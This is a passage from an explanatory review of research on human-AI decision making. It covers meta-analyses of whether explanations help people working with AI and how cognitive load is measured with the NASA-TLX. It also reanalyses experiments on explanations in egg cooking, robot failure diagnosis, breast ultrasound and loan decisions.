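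Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a slight correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it.

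But people using AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less emphasis on explanations and study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026, the same team published an analysis of generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for experiments, selected them and extracted the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

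This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable recent result for explanations, but the gain is measured against people who had no AI, and the result comes from comparing different experiments. The experiments with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They describe these analyses as exploratory and say that they do not establish causes.

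Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compares decisions supported by explained AI with unaided decisions. Any gain measured this way includes the benefit of both the AI's advice and the explanation. The analysis covers 4,589 participants, but increasing the sample size can't separate the two effects.

Schemmer and colleagues' null result is compatible with the gains from heatmaps, because an average across many explanations and tasks can be close to zero even if some explanations help a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between experiments in both of their analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to how much any particular explanation helps.

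### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason is that only some explanations let people check the AI's answer. A heatmap on a circuit board marks a spot that the worker can compare with the reference image. If nothing is wrong there, the low quality score is probably a mistake. A feature attribution for a loan shows which inputs moved the AI's output, but it gives the participant no independent way to check whether the applicant will repay.

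The example photographs of food also let people check the AI's answer. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The similar plates it displayed were therefore plates of fries, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the mistake.

The heatmaps may have helped because they showed workers how the AI reached its score, or simply because they showed them where to look. In the second case, a circle drawn by a colleague might have worked just as well. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because no group saw marks from another source. The distinction may not matter to a factory manager, but it matters to anyone who takes the result as evidence that understanding the AI improves decisions.

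Expertise should also affect the results, because people need some knowledge to judge whether an explanation makes sense. But when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no relevant experience, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for factory workers. The reference image probably supplied most of the knowledge that the online workers lacked. A layperson reading a chest X-ray would have no comparable help.

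People can also learn from experience when to trust an AI, if they find out whether its answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

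They then looked at the experiments with explanations, and compared people using AI with the better of the person or the AI alone. Without feedback, people using AI did worse (g = −0.31). With feedback they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. The estimate with feedback comes from only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied the feedback itself. Feedback is therefore a promising idea to test, but its effect is not established. It may also be hard to provide for loan decisions, because an officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

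The results also depend on how good the AI is compared with the people using it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

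| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. We can roughly estimate how much this judgement matters. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right about 95% of the time on birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and about 88% of the time on hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe would reach those scores. People scored within 5 points of this limit on birds but 19 points below it on hotel reviews.

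An explanation could improve people's accuracy on the hotel reviews in two ways. It could persuade them to copy the AI every time, including its mistakes, which would raise their accuracy from 69% to 73%. It could also help them recognise some of the reviews the AI got wrong, which they would have to do to exceed 73%.

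## How is cognitive load measured?

Two loan officers can make equally good decisions from the same chart, one at a glance and the other only by concentrating hard, so cognitive load has to be measured separately from task success. Researchers usually ask people to rate how hard a task was. Some also time people's reactions to a second task, or record their eye, heart or brain activity. These measures often disagree, and researchers dispute what the most popular one, a questionnaire from NASA, measures.

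### Why one total is not enough

Cognitive load theory begins with working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. It can hold only a few new items at once, and people soon lose them unless they make an effort to keep them in mind. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed the theory in the 1980s to explain how the design of teaching materials helps or hinders learning. Kosch, Karolus and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, describe the three kinds of load that the theory came to distinguish:

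- intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material itself
- extraneous load, which comes from the way the material is presented
- germane load, which is the effort of finding patterns and building understanding.

The loan officer's chart can produce all three types of load. She has to weigh debt, income and a recent job change together, which is intrinsic load. If the legend is on another page, she also has to remember what red means, which is extraneous load. Working out why the AI treats a new job as a risk, and whether that makes sense for someone who moved to a better-paid job, is germane load.

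Suppose we could count load in units, and the bank moved the legend next to the bars.

| Source of load | Legend on another page | Legend beside the bars |
|---|---|---|
| The material | 3 | 3 |
| Poor presentation | 3 | 1 |
| Building understanding | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

With the better layout, the officer uses the capacity she saved to think about the applicant. An evaluator who saw only her total cognitive load would conclude that moving the legend had not helped.

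A workload rating does not show what caused the load. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 people wrote emails using information from an attachment. Each person worked with a clear attachment, one that contained more relevant details, and one that buried the details in unformatted text. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were 48 for the clear attachment, 53 for the one with more details and 51 for the badly formatted one. The last two did not differ significantly, although reducing the load would require a simpler task in one case and a better layout in the other.

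Sweller later stopped treating germane load as a separate kind of load and described it as the capacity a person spends on intrinsic load. This simplifies the theory, but a total load score still doesn't show how much of the officer's capacity went to thinking about the applicant and how much to finding the legend.

### Load, workload and effort

Studies often use "cognitive load", "mental workload" and "mental effort" interchangeably, but the load a task imposes can differ from the effort a person puts in. A complicated chart places a high load on anyone who tries to understand it, but an officer who ignores it and clicks "reject" makes very little effort. A low effort rating can mean that an explanation was easy to understand or that people ignored it.

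The concept of mental workload comes from research in the 1970s and 1980s on pilots and other operators of machines. Hart and Staveland (1988), who introduced the NASA questionnaire in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost to a person of achieving a particular level of performance. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, instead define it as the proportion of a person's capacity that a task uses. An officer absorbed in an interesting file might use most of her capacity without feeling much cost.

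Confusion about what the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures is widespread. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers that had measured mental workload, all from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). They counted 22 different terms for what the questionnaire was supposed to measure, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load".

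Kosch and colleagues use "cognitive load" and "mental workload" as synonyms because researchers in the field do. Babaei and colleagues advise against this because the two concepts come from different theories and may not refer to the same thing. They recommend measuring cognitive load with scales developed and tested for that purpose. Some of these scales have separate questions for the different kinds of load, but such questions work only if people can tell why something was hard. For example, a trainee may think lending is complicated when the chart is what made the task hard.

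### One question about effort

The simplest recommended scale is a single question, which the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After a task, people rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The rating takes a few seconds, so a researcher can repeat it after every loan file.

Repeating the rating matters because effort varies from file to file. Suppose an officer rates nine files at 2 and a difficult one at 8. Her average is 2.6 and her peak is 8. If the researcher asks only once, at the end of the session, her answer could reflect either figure or something in between. A bank that wants to avoid mistakes on difficult files needs to know the peak, while one worried about tiredness may care more about the total over the day.

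A single question can't show where the effort came from, but it may still detect differences well. De Waard and Lewis-Evans cite a study of pilots in which a different one-question effort scale was more sensitive than the six scales of the NASA questionnaire.

### The NASA-TLX, worked through

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Hart and Staveland chose the scales after analysing ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations.

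In the original procedure, people also see all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and choose the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The table shows how this might work for a loan officer who has just finished a set of files.

| Scale | What the officer rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
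|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How well she did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |
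| Total | | 240 | 15 | 790 |

Her weighted score is 790 / 15 = 52.7. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings, which gives the raw TLX. Her raw score is 240 / 6 = 40.

The weighted score is higher because mental demand and effort, her two highest ratings, get 60% of the weight (9 of 15 points), compared with a third in the raw score. The raw score also gives a sixth of the weight to physical demand, which is nearly always low for someone sitting at a screen.

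In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), Hart surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed the questionnaire and found 29 that compared its raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

Babaei and colleagues prefer the raw version because they consider the weights somewhat arbitrary. They point out that someone who chooses consistently always gives the top scale a third of the total weight and the bottom scale none, even if the two are almost equally important.

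Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they show what each person found demanding. They ran an online experiment in which people read a chart, rated the task with one version of the TLX, and then used the full TLX to rate the experience of filling in the first one. The seven people who started with the full version had an average weighted score of 65.3 for the chart task and a raw score of 51.8. They took a median of 156 seconds to fill it in, compared with 81 seconds for the ten people given the raw version, and found it more frustrating (a median of 70 against 40). Only 20 people completed the experiment, so these figures are rough. The experiment also can't show whether the weighted or raw score is more accurate, because the participants' true workload is unknown.

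In practice, the most important step is to report which version was used. Of the 75 CHI papers, only 14 explicitly reported using the raw version and two the weighted one, so a reader often can't tell whether a published score was calculated like the officer's 52.7 or her 40. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, so the officer's score would be well above average by one method and slightly below it by the other.

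Workload scores are easy to overinterpret, even when the method is clear. A score of 80 doesn't mean twice the workload of 40, because the steps on the scale don't represent equal amounts of workload. Having no task doesn't necessarily produce a score of zero either. Two groups of people who only had to wait averaged 12.0 and 14.8.

### The performance scale runs backwards

Five of the scales run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, with its ends labelled "Perfect" and "Failure" in some versions. The officer's rating of 30 therefore means she thought she had done fairly well.

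If she had assumed that a higher number meant better performance, she would have marked 70 to express the same opinion. Her raw score would then have been 280 / 6 = 46.7 instead of 40, and her weighted score 910 / 15 = 60.7 instead of 52.7. An analyst who reversed her original answer, wrongly believing it needed correction, would produce the same error.

This mistake could reverse a study's result. Suppose an explanation makes officers more confident that they decided well and changes nothing else. Their performance ratings should fall, which would lower their workload scores. If they misread the scale, their ratings will rise, and the explanation will appear to increase their workload. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found that performance ratings varied widely in their experiment, and they suggest keeping each scale's definition on screen.

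Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is higher when people's answers to the questions rise and fall together. The usual minimum is 0.7. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a study of how people experience a mouse task when they believe AI is involved, used the raw TLX to save time and reported an alpha of 0.69. Babaei and colleagues found 0.74 in their own experiment. Both values are acceptable or nearly so, but a good alpha doesn't show that the questionnaire measures workload.

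### Measuring load without a questionnaire

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves over. For example, a computer could beep every four to eight seconds while the officer reviews files, and she would press a button as fast as she could after each beep. If she took 0.40 seconds on average with the AI's prediction alone and 0.55 seconds with the chart, the chart probably left her with less spare capacity.

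This method doesn't depend on her memory or her opinion of the chart, but the beeps add to the load they are meant to measure. She may also decide to concentrate on the button and neglect the files. People also seem to have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, so a chart could overload her visual capacity without slowing her response to the beeps.

Researchers can also record the body's response to load. Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and breathing, heartbeat, the skin's electrical conductivity and brain activity can change too. An eye tracker or a cap of electrodes can follow these signals from moment to moment without interrupting the officer, so a researcher could in principle see which part of the chart she found difficult.

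Physiological signals can also change for reasons other than cognitive load. Pupils respond to light, so a bright chart and a dark one could produce different readings even if they were equally easy to understand. Movement and stress affect heart and skin measurements. People differ in which signals respond most, and researchers usually need a resting measurement from each person for comparison.

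The signals can also contradict one another. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) note in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that researchers commonly take a steadier interval between heartbeats as a sign of high workload. But in some of the experiments they discuss, harder tasks made the intervals less steady.

### Do the ratings measure workload?

Hart and Staveland acknowledged from the start that workload has no objective standard and no physical unit. Researchers therefore can't check a workload score against a reference value and can only test whether scores change as expected, for example by rising when a task gets harder.

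Babaei and colleagues ran such a test with 98 people, who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and people pressed the bar when they saw the group they wanted. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People with the hard version needed an average of 11.8 steps per character, compared with 5.6 for the easy version. Yet they reported a lower workload, with an average raw TLX score of 48, against 52 for the easy version. The difference in scores was not statistically significant.

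A newer questionnaire, in which people rate 17 separate demands such as short-term memory, also showed no significant difference. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, where 1 would mean they ranked everyone in the same order. If both measure workload, they should agree much more closely.

The TLX's failure to detect the harder version is weaker evidence against it than it seems. People with the hard version needed about twice as many steps, but each step took half as long. The published averages imply that people typed at almost the same speed in both versions, about 5.6 seconds per character in the easy one and 5.9 in the hard one, so they may not have felt that they were working harder.

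Each person also tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with. De Waard and Lewis-Evans had warned that researchers who rely on ratings alone should compare them only between conditions that the same people experienced, because the scales have no fixed reference points. The experiment by Kuo and colleagues met this condition, since each participant did an easier version and two harder versions of the same task. Some did the email task, while others did a task on shopping websites or one with a chatbot. In all three tasks, people gave both harder versions significantly higher TLX scores than the easier one.

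The TLX can therefore detect differences in difficulty, at least when people have experienced both versions. Many studies of explanations give each person only one version. Finding no difference in TLX scores in such a study is poor evidence that the explanations were equally demanding.

A more basic objection is that different measures of workload often disagree. In one study that Matthews and colleagues cite, people's ratings and the readings from five kinds of body sensor were largely unrelated. Matthews and colleagues also compared TLX scores with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. People with higher overall scores did significantly worse on only four of the ten. Ratings on the TLX's performance scale alone matched actual performance on seven.

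The TLX total includes people's rating of their own performance. If a study of explanations finds that people with lower workload made better decisions, part of that link may come from this rating rather than from any effect of load on decisions.

Matthews and colleagues offer two ways to interpret the ratings. One distinguishes representational measures, which correspond to something real, as kilograms correspond to mass, from operational measures, which are worth using if they predict something important. De Winter argued in 2014 that workload ratings are mainly operational, and that the TLX is popular largely because it was already popular. On this view, a bank could use TLX scores to predict which officers will make mistakes late in the day without deciding what workload is. But it would need evidence that the scores predict mistakes, and in the typing experiment their correlation with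 performance was only −0.23.

The other interpretation is that the ratings measure how well people feel they are coping, which may be only loosely related to what their brains are doing. This seems the safer reading for most studies of explanations. If officers give one chart a lower score than another, the researcher learns that it felt less demanding, but not that it took up less working memory.

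De Waard and Lewis-Evans agree that the ratings are operational but see disagreement between measures as useful. If ratings, performance and body signals always agreed, researchers would need only one of them. Suppose an officer's decisions stay accurate all afternoon while her effort ratings rise. Her accuracy alone would not show that she is working harder to maintain it and may have little capacity left for an unusual file.

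Hart had made a similar point in the 2006 survey. Good performance can require an unacceptable amount of effort, and a dull monitoring task can be surprisingly tiring, so designers need to know about both workload and performance. Hart judged the TLX "reliably sensitive to experimentally important manipulations" over its first 20 years. Critics complained that the six scales tend to rise and fall together, and Hart replied that they all measure some aspect of the same thing. That is a reasonable defence of the total score, but it is in tension with Hart's other claim that the separate scales help designers find the source of a problem, since the scales are less useful for that the more closely they move together.

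Hart also conceded that when scores don't differ, it is almost impossible to tell whether the scale failed to detect a real difference or there was none. Another limit Hart conceded is that researchers have no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. So a bank can use the TLX to choose between two charts, but not to certify that either is easy enough.

### Forecasting the ratings with simulated users

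All these methods require people to do the task first. Kuo and colleagues tested whether AI agents could forecast TLX scores instead. They collected ratings from 162 people, 54 for each of three tasks, and had agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same tasks. The forecasts were closest when the agents took the role of a human and carried out the task before rating it. In the chatbot task, the agents' average ratings reached a correlation of 0.83 with people's.

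That figure probably overstates the agents' performance, because it covers all six scales together. Anyone who knows that computer tasks require more mental than physical activity could get some correlation without knowing which version of the task was harder.

The agents rated both harder versions of each task as more demanding than the easier one, but on the shopping websites they ranked the two harder versions in the opposite order from people. One version had more complicated steps, such as having to buy a four-pack when single items were out of stock. The other had a worse layout, which hid product names until the user pointed at them. People gave the complicated version an average of 26 out of 100 and the badly laid-out one 33. The agents gave them 31 and 25, and their comments did not mention the hidden names.

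The agents' scores could also be far too low. For the email task with the clear attachment, people's scores averaged 48 and the agents' averaged 10. The researchers could correct much of this error, but only by using the ratings they had collected from people.

Kuo and colleagues propose using such forecasts to improve early designs before user studies, not to replace those studies. For an explanation, a designer might learn from a forecast that a new chart is more demanding than the old one. But the forecast could not reliably show whether the problem is the complexity of the reasons or the layout, which the designer would need to know to fix it.

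## Do explanations lighten or add to cognitive load?

An explanation gives people more to read, which should add to their cognitive load, but it may also save them some thinking, which should reduce it. A loan officer's load will probably fall if spending one minute on the chart of reasons saves her three minutes of searching the file, but it will probably rise if she searches the file anyway.

Longer and more complicated explanations take people longer to use. But people seldom report a higher cognitive load with an explanation than without one. In two experiments they reported a lower load, and in both the explanation gave them much of the answer.

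### The cost of reading

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity in an explanation slow people down. They wrote sets of rules for an imaginary AI system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the roughly 370 who passed the practice questions.

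Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

Defining new concepts can make rules shorter but slower to use. For example, a bank's rules might define a "stretched" applicant as someone whose debts exceed 40% of income and who has held a job for less than a year. Later rules can then say "stretched" instead of listing both conditions, but the loan officer has to find the definition and keep it in mind. Participants in the experiment were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions in full.

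None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took more time instead of making more mistakes. Participants also rated explanations with more lines or concepts as harder to use.

The experiment can't show whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read, because nobody could have done the tasks without the rules.

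Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to predict the cognitive load of reading line graphs from a model that predicts house prices. Each graph shows how the price changes with one factor. To estimate the load, the researchers counted "visual chunks", the stretches of a line between its turning points. A line that rises, falls and rises again has three.

They then timed 305 people as they memorised charts with different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars. On a logarithmic scale of time, a bar added about two-thirds as much as a straight line with its own graph. But the whole formula, which also included people's age and how well they remembered the charts, explained only 34% of the variation in reading time.

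Abdul and colleagues used these results to build COGAM, a program that smooths the curves, replaces some of them with bars and drops the least informative factors. After testing it on 398 people, they reported that COGAM could reduce cognitive load without making the explanation a worse guide to house prices. However, 1,858 people had attempted the study, and most failed a test of chart reading, so the result may not hold for people who find charts difficult.

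In a follow-up study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), 57 people rated the mental effort of reading 144 line graphs on Paas's nine-point scale. The number of peaks and valleys alone explained 86.4% of the variation in the graphs' average ratings. This figure is much higher than 34% partly because averaging each graph's ratings across at least 12 people evens out individual differences.

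The researchers had also removed all labels from the graphs, so participants rated only the shapes. A loan officer might have to think for quite a while about a straight line showing that the AI rejects richer applicants more often, even though the line has no peaks or valleys.

Even a simple explanation takes up working time. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes interviews in which two clinicians thought aloud while looking at explanations of an AI's predictions about hospital patients. They averaged 17 seconds on a feature attribution and over 30 seconds on the slowest type. At those speeds, a loan officer with forty files a day would spend about 11 minutes a day on feature attributions, or over 20 minutes on the slowest type.

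### Cooking the perfect egg

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of cognitive load with and without explanations. The researchers asked 213 people to make soft-boiled eggs in a simulated cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system suggested a value for each setting, but some were wrong, and participants had to correct them.

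The AI used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when nobody knows exactly how they affect the result. It tries a few settings, estimates which others look promising and tries those next. Engineers use it to tune industrial machines, and the researchers chose eggs because most people know something about cooking them.

After practising on a chicken egg, each participant cooked three eggs with only the AI's suggested values, then three more with the values and an explanation. They had five attempts at each egg and learned after each attempt whether it was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. The explanation showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. A third of the participants saw it as a bar chart, a third as a list of rules and a third as a short text. Everyone filled in the NASA-TLX after each set of three eggs.

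| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| Trials needed for a perfect egg (average) | 2.39 | about 1.6 |
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Physical demand | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Temporal demand | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Raw TLX, as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |

With explanations, people made nearly twice as many perfect eggs and needed fewer trials. Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the raw TLX total did not. The three explanation formats did not differ significantly in success, trials or load. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explanations improved performance without adding to cognitive load, and that designers can choose whichever format users prefer.

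### The total hides a fall in load

The raw TLX total barely changed because of a scoring problem. A higher number on the standard performance scale means worse performance, but Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the rise from 37.4 to 54.4 as an improvement, which fits the larger number of perfect eggs. They should therefore have reversed the performance ratings before adding them to the total.

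The averages in the paper's appendix indicate that they did not. Adding the six ratings as published and dividing by six gives 44.8 (268.9 / 6) without explanations and 44.1 (264.3 / 6) with them, which match the published totals. Mental demand, effort and frustration fell by a combined 20.5 points with explanations, but the 17-point rise in performance cancelled most of that.

If we reverse the performance ratings, they become 62.6 and 45.6, and the total falls from 49.0 to 42.6, a drop of 6.4 points instead of less than one. Some of this drop reflects people's greater sense of success rather than less work. If we leave performance out, the average of the other five scales falls from 46.3 to 42.0.

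Testing whether the corrected drop in cognitive load is statistically significant would require each participant's answers. But the researchers were, if anything, too cautious in concluding only that explanations did not increase the load.

### Why the eggs may have got easier

It is less certain that the explanations caused the improvement, because everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first. By the second set, participants had made up to 15 attempts, plus the practice egg. Chakraborty and colleagues used a different egg each time so that nobody could reuse the same settings, but participants could still learn how the cooker responds to the sliders. Tiredness may have had the opposite effect.

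A group that cooked both sets without explanations would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. The lack of such a group doesn't affect the comparison between formats, since all three groups followed the same order.

The explanations also helped people with the answer itself. For the ostrich egg, the AI suggested a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, an egg temperature of 32°C and a yolk temperature of 63°C. The correct values were 0.7, 34°C and 62°C. The text explanation advised a ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, an egg temperature between 32°C and 34°C, and a yolk temperature between 61°C and 62°C. This showed people which way to move each slider and roughly how far.

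The advised ranges covered 1/6 of the slider for the ratio, 2/35 for egg temperature and 1/30 for yolk temperature. Together, that is about 1/3,000 of the possible combinations. The explanation removed most of the guesswork, though it didn't make the task 3,000 times easier, because people didn't search at random.

For a loan officer, the equivalent would be an AI that suggests lending 15,000 euros, with an "explanation" advising her to lend between 9,000 and 11,000. That could improve her decision and save her effort without helping her understand why 15,000 was wrong. If her only goal is to choose a good amount, the advice still counts towards usability under the ISO definition. But it doesn't show that understanding an AI reduces cognitive load. To test that, researchers could give everyone the ranges and only some people the reasons for them.

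This may also be why the format made no difference. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the bar chart, rules and text all contained the same information, and people could use it in any form. The explanations were also accurate, so nobody had to work out whether to trust them.

The researchers did not record how long people took. Participants needed fewer trials with explanations, but each trial may have taken longer.

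### Finding out why a robot failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) avoided order effects by randomly assigning 70 people to work either with or without explanations, and also recorded time.

Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose that object from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The robot had learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which lead to rewards.

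Everyone saw a video and four still images of the robot's attempt. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each still, showing what the robot's surroundings would have had to look like for it to choose the right action. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

People with explanations identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without. They also reported a significantly lower workload on the raw TLX. The average time per scenario did not differ significantly (3.55 minutes with explanations and 3.68 minutes without). People with explanations had four more images to look at, but they probably saved about as much time searching for the cause.

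The recorded time included watching the video and writing a comment, which could have hidden a small difference. The explanation group was slower in only one scenario, where a non-essential object was missing. They took 4.37 minutes, compared with 3.80 for the control group, but this difference was not significant either. This was also the hardest scenario, and only 27% of the explanation group got it right.

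Here too, the explanation contained much of the answer. If the generated image shows a microwave and the still doesn't, the participant has probably found the missing object. The researchers had trained the robot in surroundings that never changed, so that any change would cause trouble. Differences between the two images were therefore a good guide to what the researchers had altered. An explanation might take longer to use if the robot failed for several reasons at once.

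### More detail for clinicians

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested whether the amount of explanation affects load. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked without AI, then used four versions of an AI system, with ten images for each:

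- a suggested diagnosis
- the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
- the same information with the suspected tumour marked on the image
- the same again, with areas of high and low confidence marked.

After each version, they rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales based on the NASA-TLX. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for the diagnosis alone.

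| Added information | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Tumour location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Location with confidence levels | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Rezaeian and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in mental demand, although they suggest that explanations reduced it until the most detailed version increased it again. The differences were also tiny. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the average rating was 0.18 lower before the most detailed version was shown and still 0.11 lower with it. Across 28 clinicians, a fall of 0.18 is equivalent to five people lowering their rating by one point, and a fall of 0.11 to three people doing so. The supposed effect of too much detail is therefore only two points across the whole group.

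The rise in stress when the system marked the tumour is somewhat better evidence of an added burden (p = 0.015). But the researchers made six such comparisons, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.008. Stress also fell when they added still more detail, which doesn't fit the idea that detail caused the rise. And because every clinician used the versions in the same order, practice and tiredness could have affected both ratings.

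Clinicians took significantly longer to make a diagnosis when they saw the AI's probabilities and the highest was below 90% than when they saw no probabilities. This suggests that they thought more about the cases the AI was less sure about.

### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found a similar effect of confidence in an experiment with 288 people. Each person was in one of six groups and accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's output, its confidence in that output and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus a different type of explanation each (example-based, feature attribution, rule-based or counterfactual).

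After each application, participants rated its difficulty from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). Cau and Spano use this rating to measure cognitive load.

No kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy. The researchers required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactual explanations came closest (p = 0.015), followed by feature attributions (p = 0.035). The paper describes the group without AI as the baseline, so even a significant gain might have come partly from the AI's advice.

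The researchers then looked separately at applications where the AI was right and where it was wrong. They conclude that when the AI was right, counterfactual explanations made people rely on it more and find the task easier, but the published numbers seem to support a different interpretation.

The analysis measures effects on accuracy in log-odds, where zero means no effect. Counterfactual explanations had an effect of +0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 for applications where the AI was right. In the usual form of this analysis, +0.87 is the effect when the AI is wrong, so the effect when it is right would be 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03. On this reading, counterfactual explanations helped people reject the AI's wrong outputs but barely changed how often they accepted the right ones.

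The result for difficulty is ambiguous in the same way. The published figure of −0.48 seems to mean that the effect of counterfactual explanations on the ratings was about half a point more favourable when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The explanations may have made applications easier when the AI was right, or harder when it was wrong. If they made people think harder about the AI's mistakes, the extra load would be useful. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, so finding out would take another experiment.

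The AI's confidence had a clearer effect. People rated applications 0.41 points easier when confidence was high (p < 0.01). The table shows averages for people who saw the AI's output. Reliance is how often they agreed with the AI.

| AI's output | Correct decisions | Reliance | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 88% | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 57% | 57% | 3.8 |
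| Wrong, high confidence | 21% | 79% | 3.4 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 28% | 72% | 3.5 |

When the AI was wrong with high confidence, people rated the applications as fairly easy but got about four in five of them wrong. A low difficulty rating may therefore mean that people saw no reason to look further, rather than that the information helped them.

### Why the results differ

Explanations probably reduce load when they do part of the user's task. The advice on egg settings and the images of the robot's expected surroundings both did this, and people reported less load. The breast cancer system and the loan explanations mostly added information about the AI's output, and load showed no clear overall change.

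The factory heatmaps and the loan chatbots also fit this pattern. The heatmaps showed workers where to look, while the chatbots gave people more to explore and took much longer to use. But these studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested the pattern directly.

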